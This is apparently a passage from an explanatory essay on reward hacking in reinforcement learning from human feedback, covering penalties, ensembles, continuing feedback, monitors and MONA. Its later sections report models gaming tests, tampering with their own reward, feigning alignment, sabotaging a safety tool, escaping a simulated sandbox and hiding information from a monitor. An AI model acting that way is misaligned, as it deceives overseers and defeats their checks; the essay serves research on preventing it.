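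To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's text. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, because the sequence is so improbable, and would gain only 0.02 in average reward.

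So catastrophic Goodhart probably does not occur in RLHF today, at least with reward models like these. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too, and two models are a small sample. Even if the errors were heavy-tailed, training would have to find the extreme answers, and a policy will hardly ever sample a one-in-a-trillion answer. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

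They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did by adjusting β. A policy that sometimes hacks can raise its average reward by making the hacks more extreme, but to stay within the KL limit it must then hack less often or give up some quality in its other answers. When the hacks already supply most of the reward, giving up quality loses less reward than hacking less often, so the other answers get worse.

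Capping the reward rules out the catastrophic case and can help with ordinary errors too. If the developer capped scores at 1, the faulty answer among the 1,000 would score no more than the good ones, and the policy would earn 0.99 even at β = 0.1. But a cap also removes any real differences between answers that would score above it, and a developer who doesn't know how good the best answers are won't know where to set it.

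### Penalising the states a policy reaches

While a chatbot answering one prompt makes a single choice, a robot or medical controller makes thousands, and each one changes the situation it faces next. The usual penalty compares the trained policy's choices with the reference policy's in each situation, but small differences can add up over many choices.

Suppose an insulin controller repeatedly chooses between a slightly larger and a slightly smaller dose, and the reference policy picks each half the time. A policy that picks the smaller dose 55% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.005 per choice. But after 1,000 choices, it will have given, on average, 100 more small doses than large ones. The reference policy would give at least that many extra small doses in fewer than one run in a thousand. The patient's blood sugar could be far outside the range the reward's designer had in mind,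 even though no single choice looked unusual.

*Correlated Proxies* therefore proposes penalising differences in the *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. It also replaces the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. If μ is the trained policy's occupancy measure and μ_base the base policy's, this is

$$\chi^2(\mu \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

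Behaviour that is 1,000 times as common as it was under the base policy contributes log 1,000, or about 7, to the average in the KL divergence, but 999 to the average in the χ² divergence. The χ² penalty is therefore much larger for behaviour that the base policy almost never showed.

This choice comes with a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over the base policy's behaviour. Measure each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward, again over the base policy's behaviour. Then

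$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

On the 1,000 answers, where ρ is 0.98, the bound guarantees a true reward of at least 0.21 for the policy trained at β = 1 and 0.60 for the one at β = 0.3, just below the actual values. For the policy at β = 0.1 it guarantees only 0.004, so it correctly gives no assurance that this policy beats the starting one. A developer who knew the correlation could tell when to stop without knowing which answer was faulty. But estimating the correlation requires true rewards for a sample of the base policy's behaviour, and a sample of 100 answers would probably miss the fault and make the correlation look perfect.

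The paper compares the two kinds of penalty in the pandemic, glucose, traffic and tomato simulations that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used for reward repair. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher values are better, so −1 is better than −2.

| Simulation | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
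|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented, or very nearly prevented, the disasters in the "no penalty" column. But in the pandemic and glucose simulations, the penalty on actions did so by leaving the policy about as good as it started. Penalising states and actions achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the glucose simulation, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. The proxy in the pandemic simulation leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and no penalty can add that missing information.

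These comparisons make all the methods look better than they would in practice, because choosing the best penalty strength requires the true reward. However, the state-based penalty also worked over a wider range of strengths. It is harder to compute, because nobody can write down how often a policy reaches each state in a large environment. The researchers trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimated the divergence from its output, so the penalty is only as accurate as that network.

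For a chatbot that gives single answers, penalising states is equivalent to penalising actions, so the only remaining choice is between χ² and KL. In the paper's language-model experiment, the base policy had a gold score of 16.37. Training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with a χ² penalty raised it to 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between the KL runs. I would not replace the KL penalty in a chatbot on this evidence. The case for replacing it is stronger in language models that use tools or hold long conversations, because their early actions affect the states they reach later.

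### Ensembles of reward models

A KL penalty treats all departures from the reference policy alike. A better penalty would discourage only those where the reward model is likely to be wrong. One sign of likely error is disagreement within an *ensemble*, a set of reward models trained for the same task. Christiano and colleagues already averaged three such models in 2017.

Suppose three reward models score the faulty answer 2, 0 and 0.1, and score every good answer close to 1. The average for the faulty answer is 0.7, so the good answers still rank higher. Taking the lowest score is more cautious and gives 0. A third option subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average. The last two options are forms of pessimism, like the method Zhu and colleagues analysed, but they use the spread among models instead of a statistical margin of error.

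*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested all three in a gold-model experiment like that of Gao and colleagues. Ensembles almost always did better than a single reward model. With best-of-n sampling, both pessimistic versions prevented overoptimisation entirely over the range tested, whereas averaging still led to it when 25% of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the pessimistic ensembles reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

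An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members make. If the three models score the faulty answer 1.9, 2 and 2.1, then the average, the lowest score and the average minus a penalty for disagreement all stay well above 1, unless the penalty is very large. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles generalised better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, and that both kinds beat single models. But some forms of reward hacking persisted in every ensemble, because all the members had similar error patterns.

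This is to be expected when the ensemble members learn from the same comparisons. If longer answers usually win in the data, training pushes every model to reward length, whatever its random starting point. If raters believe that a robot hand is holding a ball when it isn't, every model that predicts their choices will reward the apparent grasp. Disagreement between the models shows where the data don't determine the reward, but it doesn't reveal where the data are misleading.

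### Pessimism about regret

Pessimism can also make a policy too cautious. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) considers every reward within a set distance of the learned one and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. Wang and colleagues argue for judging policies instead by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. Their method, distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO), picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across plausible rewards.

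For instance, suppose answers A, B and C have learned rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the errors in these rewards add up to at most 0.5. Under DRO, the policy gives A and B half the time each, since spreading its choices limits the harm any one error can do. Under DRRO, it gives A 70% of the time and B 30%. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks all the answers correctly, even if the gaps between their rewards are wrong, the DRRO policy gets at least as much true reward as the DRO policy.

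That condition excludes the most dangerous errors. Among the 1,000 answers, the errors add up to 2 points. With that budget, DRO gives each of the 100 highest-scoring answers 1% of the time and earns 0.99. DRRO always gives the faulty answer and earns nothing, because that answer might be even better than its score and DRRO counts the regret of missing it. In this example, DRRO would stop giving the faulty answer only if the budget reached 99 points.

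The practical version of DRRO adds a bonus to the rewards used in GRPO. The bonus favours high-scoring answers that the policy rarely gives, and it grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Wang and colleagues tested it on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. Another reward model supplied the gold score, and the proxy agreed with it on 85.7% of comparisons. Each figure below is the highest improvement in gold score during training, averaged over five runs. None of the methods compared used an explicit KL penalty.

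| Method | Peak gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| DRRO | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, average minus disagreement | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 |
| DRO | 0.79 |

DRRO's peak was 13% higher than GRPO's, and DRO did much worse than using no protection. The proxy's errors in this experiment were evidently not like the one among the 1,000 answers. The ensembles also peaked below plain PPO, which contradicts the earlier finding that they almost always help. Ensembles may be more sensitive to the set-up than they appeared in the first tests.

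The advantage of DRRO also depends on how it is implemented and tuned. A simpler version, which gave the whole bonus to one answer in each group, peaked at only 1.17. Wang and colleagues used the gold model to set the initial error budget and tune other settings, though never to train the policy directly. A developer without a gold model would have to use human judgements to choose these settings. A higher peak also doesn't remove the need to stop training, since performance can deteriorate under every method once the policy has moved too far.

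### Feedback that stops too early

The alternative to constraining the policy is to keep training the reward model on what the policy does. Christiano and colleagues tested how much this matters by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The synthetic labels were computed from the real game score, so rater error did not affect the results.

Agents did poorly when their reward model was trained only on early play. In Pong, where players score by hitting a ball past their opponent, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to volleys that repeated the same sequence of events endlessly. Christiano and colleagues explain that such a reward model captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses constantly and rarely scores, so clips of its play would show few examples of winning a point.

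Ibarz and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they froze trained reward models and used them to train new agents from scratch. The reward models came from their most successful runs on nine Atari games and had learned from up to 6,800 comparisons spread over all of training. The new agents therefore had a finished reward model from the first step.

The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than those that had trained alongside the reward model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, with the learned reward rising while the game score collapsed. A new agent doesn't follow the same course of training as the old one, so it can reach behaviour that the raters never saw.

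Ibarz and colleagues published videos of the exploits rather than describing them game by game, but they identified a general cause. The reward models matched the game's score closely over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25 steps, the length of the clips. A model may have learned roughly when a reward arrives without learning exactly what triggers it. For example, if it rewards the moments before the player picks up an object, an agent could collect reward by repeatedly approaching the object and retreating.

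Continuing feedback can close such loopholes because the exploit starts to appear in the clips that raters label. The researchers saw game scores drop temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but they found persistent hacking only when the feedback had stopped. Correction isn't immediate, since human raters labelled new clips about every six hours, and the agent took roughly 1.2 million steps in that time. The rate of labelling also fell as training went on, so raters would provide fewer new comparisons to correct an exploit that emerged late.

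### What continuing feedback can't repair

New labels correct the reward model only where raters object to what they see. In some of Ibarz and colleagues' runs, human raters taught the wrong goal. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised the character's death, although the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

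Raters also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent headed in a promising direction. This produced what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. Feedback continued throughout these runs but didn't help enough, because each clip showed something the raters wanted more of, and the problem was visible only over a longer period.

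### Searching for faults before the policy finds them

Ordinary online feedback can correct an exploit only once it is common enough to turn up in the samples, and by then the policy has already learned it. *Adversarial training* of a reward model would use a search program to look for exploits before the policy learns them. The program finds answers that the reward model scores suspiciously high, people judge them, and the reward model is trained on their corrections.

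Picking the highest-scoring of the 1,000 answers reveals the fault immediately. If raters compared that answer with good ones 100 times, they would reject it about 73 times, enough to lower its score sharply. Random comparisons would almost never pair it with a good answer.

A useful search, however, would be limited to answers that the policy could plausibly learn to give. The sequence that Kwa and colleagues found by searching Starling was so improbable that no ordinary policy would write it. Correcting thousands of such sequences might make the reward model more robust to gibberish without making it better at judging the fluent, misleading answers that a policy is likely to produce. The search also needs a judge who can recognise the fault, and relying on the ensemble's disagreement would miss errors that all its members share.

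### Updating the reward model from the policy

Collecting new labels and retraining a large reward model after every policy update would be very expensive. Developers can instead train the policy for a while, retrain the reward model with new labels, and repeat.

Huang and colleagues' method, R2M, updates the reward model using the policy's hidden states (its internal activations) and avoids most of this work. It passes the hidden states through a small added network and gives them more weight as training proceeds. After each policy update, it retrains only this network and the final scoring layer, using the reward model's own scores as labels. Another loss term widens the gaps between scores when the answers have become hard to tell apart.

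Huang and colleagues also tested a version that updates the scoring layer alone, using the model's own scores as labels but without the hidden states. The table compares these with a fixed reward model, using GRPO in each case. The first two results columns show length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last shows the win rate for summaries of Reddit posts.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-3B | LLaMA3-8B | Summaries |
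|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 22.7% | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Scoring layer updated | 23.5% | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| R2M | 25.8% | 35.6% | 81.0% |

Training a reward model on its own labels doesn't reliably improve results; it helped a little in dialogue but did clear harm in summarisation. The hidden states seem to account for the improvement over a fixed reward model. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise in a separate test with LLaMA, the win rate fell from 34.5% to 25.4%, below the 28.4% achieved with a fixed reward model.

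It is less clear whether R2M extends the range over which the reward model is reliable. Policies trained with R2M moved further from their starting point and still scored better on the benchmarks, which is encouraging. But Huang and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, not on the new ones the policy had learned to write. They also did not run a gold-model experiment, which would show whether true quality peaks later. Hidden states may help the reward model recognise the kinds of answers raters have already preferred, but they contain no information about how raters would judge an exploit the raters have never seen.

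### Combining a penalty with new labels

A penalty and new labels work best together. The penalty slows the policy's changes, so raters have time to find an error in the reward model while the policy is still useful. Once they have corrected the error, the developer can relax the penalty. In the example with 1,000 answers, correcting the one faulty score would let the developer lower β from 0.3 to 0.1, which would raise the true reward from 0.62 to more than 0.99.

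How often developers can do this depends on how long each judgement takes. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that a person could label 750 pairs of Atari clips in an hour, so a full set of 6,800 took about nine hours. Wen and colleagues allowed ten minutes for judging a program, and at that rate 6,800 judgements would take more than 1,100 hours. Developers who train policies on long and difficult tasks will therefore have to rely more on the penalty, and accept that it suppresses good changes along with bad ones.

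Developers will also have to rely on the KL penalty where raters can't see the fault. If raters believed the worthless answer was worth 2, new labels would not correct its score. A KL penalty with β = 0.3 would still limit that answer to 18% of the policy's output, but it would also reduce the improvement on every prompt where the raters were right.

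## Whether human feedback removes hacking learned from automatic tests

Many developers now train reasoning and coding models without a learned reward on tasks where a program can check the answer. The automatic check is still a proxy reward, and models have learned to exploit it. RLHF then has to correct hacking that the model learned in another part of its training.

### Rewards that a program can check

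*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. A program determined one reward by comparing the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers and by running its code for programming problems on test cases. The model earned a second reward, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

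DeepSeek said it did not use learned reward models on these tasks because it had seen policies hack them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would take a lot of computing and complicate the process. Each training step used 512 answers, so the checks scored more than five million answers over 10,400 steps. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.001), and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. This let the model move a long way from its starting point, which would be risky with a reward model that is reliable only near that point. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

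The checks scored only the answer and its format. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance but suited human readers. It also brought back learned reward models for helpfulness and safety on general questions. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 comparisons judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than by people. The final stage of training ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

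### Passing the tests without doing the task

A test checks whether a program gives the expected results on certain inputs, but the developer wants a program that works. A model can pass the test by storing the expected results in the program, or by making the program exit before the test has checked anything. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that language model developers began to encounter reward hacking as they turned to reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development.

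Agents that work on whole software projects have more ways to cheat. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to fix a bug but instead fetched a later version of the software that already contained the fix. The tests passed, but this did not show that the agents could work out the fix from the bug report. The developers then had a separate "hack agent" search the training environments for such leaks, which they closed until it found no more.

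Finding every flaw in the training environments is hard. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit of its environments before training, yet 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories were merged during the run. Some environments had revealed the names of hidden tests or left the correct solution in the project's version history. Others contained tasks with no problem statement.

Broken tasks are a particular danger because of how the training algorithm compares answers. GRPO, which DeepSeek used, samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

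$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely. Suppose the group has 16 answers, and each earns 1 for passing and 0 for failing. If eight answers solve the problem honestly and a ninth passes by cheating, all nine have an advantage of about 0.9. If the problem can't be solved honestly and one answer passes by cheating, the cheating answer has an advantage of about 3.9, and the 15 honest failures become less likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that environments that are open to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, which is consistent with this arithmetic.

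A model can't learn a hack that it never tries. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning alone failed to produce hacking in Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Many experiments therefore give the model hints about possible hacks, so they can't show how often a model would find them by itself. *Countdown-Code* (2026) criticises earlier demonstrations for using such interventions, and argues that an imperfect reward and enough optimisation can produce hacking in an otherwise well-behaved model.

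### Three things human feedback might do

Human feedback *prevents* a hack if the policy never learns it. It *suppresses* a hack if the policy has learned the hack but stops using it in the situations the feedback covers. It *removes* the tendency to hack if the policy also stops hacking in other situations, even where hacking would earn reward.

These claims need different evidence. To show prevention, researchers have to compare training runs with and without the feedback. To show suppression, they can test the policy on prompts like those used in the feedback. Showing removal requires tests in situations unlike those prompts, and the conclusion is never quite certain because nobody can test every situation. If a policy behaves well on the prompts raters judged, that might reflect prevention, suppression or removal.

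The RLHF objective scores only responses to the training prompts, which is a reason to expect RLHF to suppress hacking without removing it. If those prompts are all conversations, the objective doesn't score what the model does in programming tasks. Good behaviour may still spread from conversations to programming, depending on how the model generalises.

### Anthropic's 2025 study

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether human feedback removes such hacking in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to hack its reward, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming environments from Anthropic's real training where those hacks worked. The model learned to use them.

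The model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that it considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to be aligned. In one case it wrote in its private reasoning that its goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, then told the user that it wanted to help people. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

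Anthropic then applied RLHF safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards the model appeared aligned in chat but remained misaligned in programming contexts. Such suppression could make the problem worse in practice, because a developer who tested the model mostly by talking to it would conclude that the training had worked. This result is about the wider misbehaviour that grew out of hacking, not how often the model still cheated on tests.

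According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, three measures worked in Anthropic's study: preventing the hacking, using more diverse RLHF safety training, and *inoculation prompting*. The success of diverse RLHF suggests that the narrow choice of prompts caused much of the problem, and that human feedback can correct agentic behaviour when the training covers it. It is weaker evidence that the training removed the unwanted behaviour, because more diverse prompts also cover more of the situations that an evaluator is likely to test.

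In inoculation prompting, the model's instructions during training describe reward hacking as acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but this no longer leads it to lie and sabotage. Instructions that strictly forbade hacking led to much more misalignment. The usual explanation is that a model that hacks against instructions also learns that it is a rule-breaker, while a model that has permission does not. According to The Decoder, Anthropic uses the method in Claude's training as a backstop against hacks that escape detection.

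### How well the study replicates

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the main experiment with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and described the available hacks in the instructions. In runs where the model learned to hack, it ended up hacking almost every time, and its misalignment rose as it learned. Runs where it never learned to hack showed no such rise. With inoculation prompts, models that hacked scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack.

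The UK AI Security Institute had more mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used other open models and, as Jose and Stastny note, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. But the models were seldom misaligned to begin with, and a commenter on their post points out that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much about the method.

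The link from hacking to wider misbehaviour therefore has independent support, although its strength varies between models. Jose and Stastny did not test RLHF, so their replication can't confirm that misalignment disappears from chat but persists in programming after such training.

An older experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), had a similar result. Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, starting with tasks that rewarded flattery. In rare cases, some models then rewrote their own reward in a later task they had not been trained on. Adding a preference model that rewarded harmless behaviour did not prevent this. Retraining the models not to exploit the early loopholes made the tampering less common. Those models are much weaker than current ones, so the rates matter less now than the finding that neither remedy eliminated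 the tampering.

### The experiment on 80 hackable environments

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which it deliberately trained a much more capable model, from its large Opus class, on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked during training or that reviewers had found hackable.

Anthropic tested the trained model in simulations where another language model simulated the computer systems. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attacked simulated infrastructure belonging to Anthropic and other organisations. It would also tamper with its own reward function, and would give advice on building bioweapons if that would satisfy a grader. In the cybersecurity simulations, the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

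According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model behaved no worse than the ordinary version on tasks that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to comply by adding that it would be graded and making the grader visible. Safety tests in ordinary conversation would have missed this, just as they would have missed the misalignment that survived RLHF in 2025.

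Anthropic reports no separate result for human feedback. It reports evidence that "alignment training environments" can substantially reduce hacking and the pursuit of reward, but not how much of that training, if any, relied on people's judgements. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether RLHF repairs the damage that hackable tests can do, though it is good evidence of the damage itself.

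For its production models, Anthropic gives much of the credit to prevention. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs of hacking, and restarted from a version that had not yet learned the behaviour. In April it froze its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration. Some faulty environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

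### Telling suppression from removal

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* shows that good test results can be hard to interpret. In one evaluation, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. Yet Anthropic concluded from this work that training directly on situations like those in an evaluation can suppress misbehaviour without generalising well to other situations. In *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic also admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of how severe the misalignment in its models was.

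A policy might also behave well because it has learned what its grader wants. To measure this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, graders reward a certain feature of computer code and the developer prefers its opposite. The other set reverses the two preferences. The researchers then compared how often each copy produced the feature:

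$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader wants it, developer doesn't}) - \text{rate}(\text{developer wants it, grader doesn't})$$

If the first copy used the feature 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points, and the model would be following the grader over the developer. A model that ignored both would have a gap of zero.

The gap tended to grow over a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. It was also larger in a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to hack than in the ordinary model, at 86 points versus 33 for one coding feature. In tests of honesty, whether the documents said that graders reward honesty or finishing the task affected the late version of o3 much more than the early one.

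This is a reason to doubt that human feedback removes hacking, even when the feedback covers agentic tasks. If a policy follows whatever it expects graders to reward, raters who punish hacking may teach it only that these raters punish hacking. Højmark and colleagues make this argument, citing Denison and MacDiarmid in support. They have not shown that RLHF works this way, because they tested versions of o3 from before safety training. Measuring the gap before and after RLHF would be a better test than checking whether the model has stopped hacking.

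Asking the model about its attitudes would not be enough either. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults, hoping this would work like an inoculation prompt. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged, and approved of its own hacks. Its stated opinions did not reveal that, once it had learned to hack, it scored higher for misalignment than hacking models that had never seen the documents. Its scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

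### Graders that follow written rules

Developers can also combine human judgement with automatic checks during training. For example, they can list what a good answer must contain and have a language model grade answers against this list, called a *rubric*. People still decide what counts as good, but they don't have to judge each answer.

OpenAI researchers tested this approach in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu and colleagues, 2024). They broke the desired response to unsafe requests into simple statements about an answer, such as whether it contains a short apology or lectures the user. A language model judged each statement, and the combined result adjusted the score from an ordinary reward model. The method scored 97.1 on a measure that penalises both unsafe answers and needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

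A rubric makes the rule visible, but the grader can still misapply it, and the rule itself can be a poor proxy. During the Mythos Preview run, Anthropic found that the model kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Honest answers often admit their limits, so a grader that looks for such admissions will also reward empty ones. The same model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, including on tasks that never mentioned one. A cruder weakness of model graders is that the order of answers can bias their verdicts, so DeepSeek had to randomise the order when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge.

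### Penalties for detected hacking

Another approach keeps the automatic test and adds a monitor to detect cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares ways of using a monitor when training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a programming task where it could overwrite the tests and a medical conversation task that partly rewarded sycophancy. The best methods performed about as well as training without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. Because the model hadn't learned the hacks beforehand, this is evidence that monitoring can prevent hacking rather than remove it. Imperfect monitors remained a problem.

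How good the monitor must be depends on how hard the task is. Suppose passing the tests earns 1, an honest attempt passes with probability p, and a hack always passes but loses c if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches a share q of hacks, honesty pays better only when

$$q > \frac{1-p}{c}$$

With a penalty of 2, the monitor must catch more than 5% of hacks when honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, more than 35% when they succeed 30% of the time, and more than half when the task is impossible. So the developer needs the best monitoring on the hardest tasks, where people are also likely to have the most trouble judging the work. A larger penalty reduces the share of hacks the monitor must catch, but it also does more harm when the monitor wrongly flags an honest answer.

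The policy may also learn to avoid detection, as some models did when Cundy and Gleave trained them against a lie detector. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with an agent that reviewed loan applications. An applicant's nationality affected how the loan performed, and a monitor checked the agent's notes for mentions of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to encode the nationality in its notes in a way the monitor missed, then used it in the decision.

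### Approving each step without rewarding its results

The loan agent's hack took two steps. It hid the information in the first, and this paid off only in the second. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) removes the incentive for such plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the reward expected to follow. MONA instead chooses the action a in state s that maximises

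$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, or a reward model trained on people's preferences. The overseer must judge the action only by what it seems likely to achieve, never by what it actually achieves.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Suppose trivial and thorough tests both earn a reward of 1 for being valid, and code that passes them earns another 1. The code always passes the trivial tests but passes the thorough ones only 40% of the time. Under ordinary training, trivial tests earn an average total of 2 and thorough tests 1.4, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA excludes the second step's reward when training the first step, so both kinds of test earn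 1. If the overseer adds 0.5 for thoroughness, the model learns to write thorough tests.

The experiment used a Gemini 1.5 Flash model and ten runs of each method. The model given ordinary training earned more of the measured reward because it wrote tests that made its own task easy. The model trained with MONA earned less but did much better on high-quality tests the researchers had kept hidden. MONA needed no extra supervision, and nobody had to detect the hack. When the researchers let approval depend on results, hacking over several steps could return.

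MONA still depends on the overseer's judgement of single actions. It can't prevent sycophancy, where one flattering answer earns the reward immediately, and a policy can still gain by making an action look more promising than it is. The method also loses good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. It only removes the incentive to learn a hack, so a model that already has the tendency from other training may keep it. In January 2025, about a year and a half before Anthropic's experiment on the 80 environments, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on existing systems because they considered the risks too limited to justify the loss in performance.
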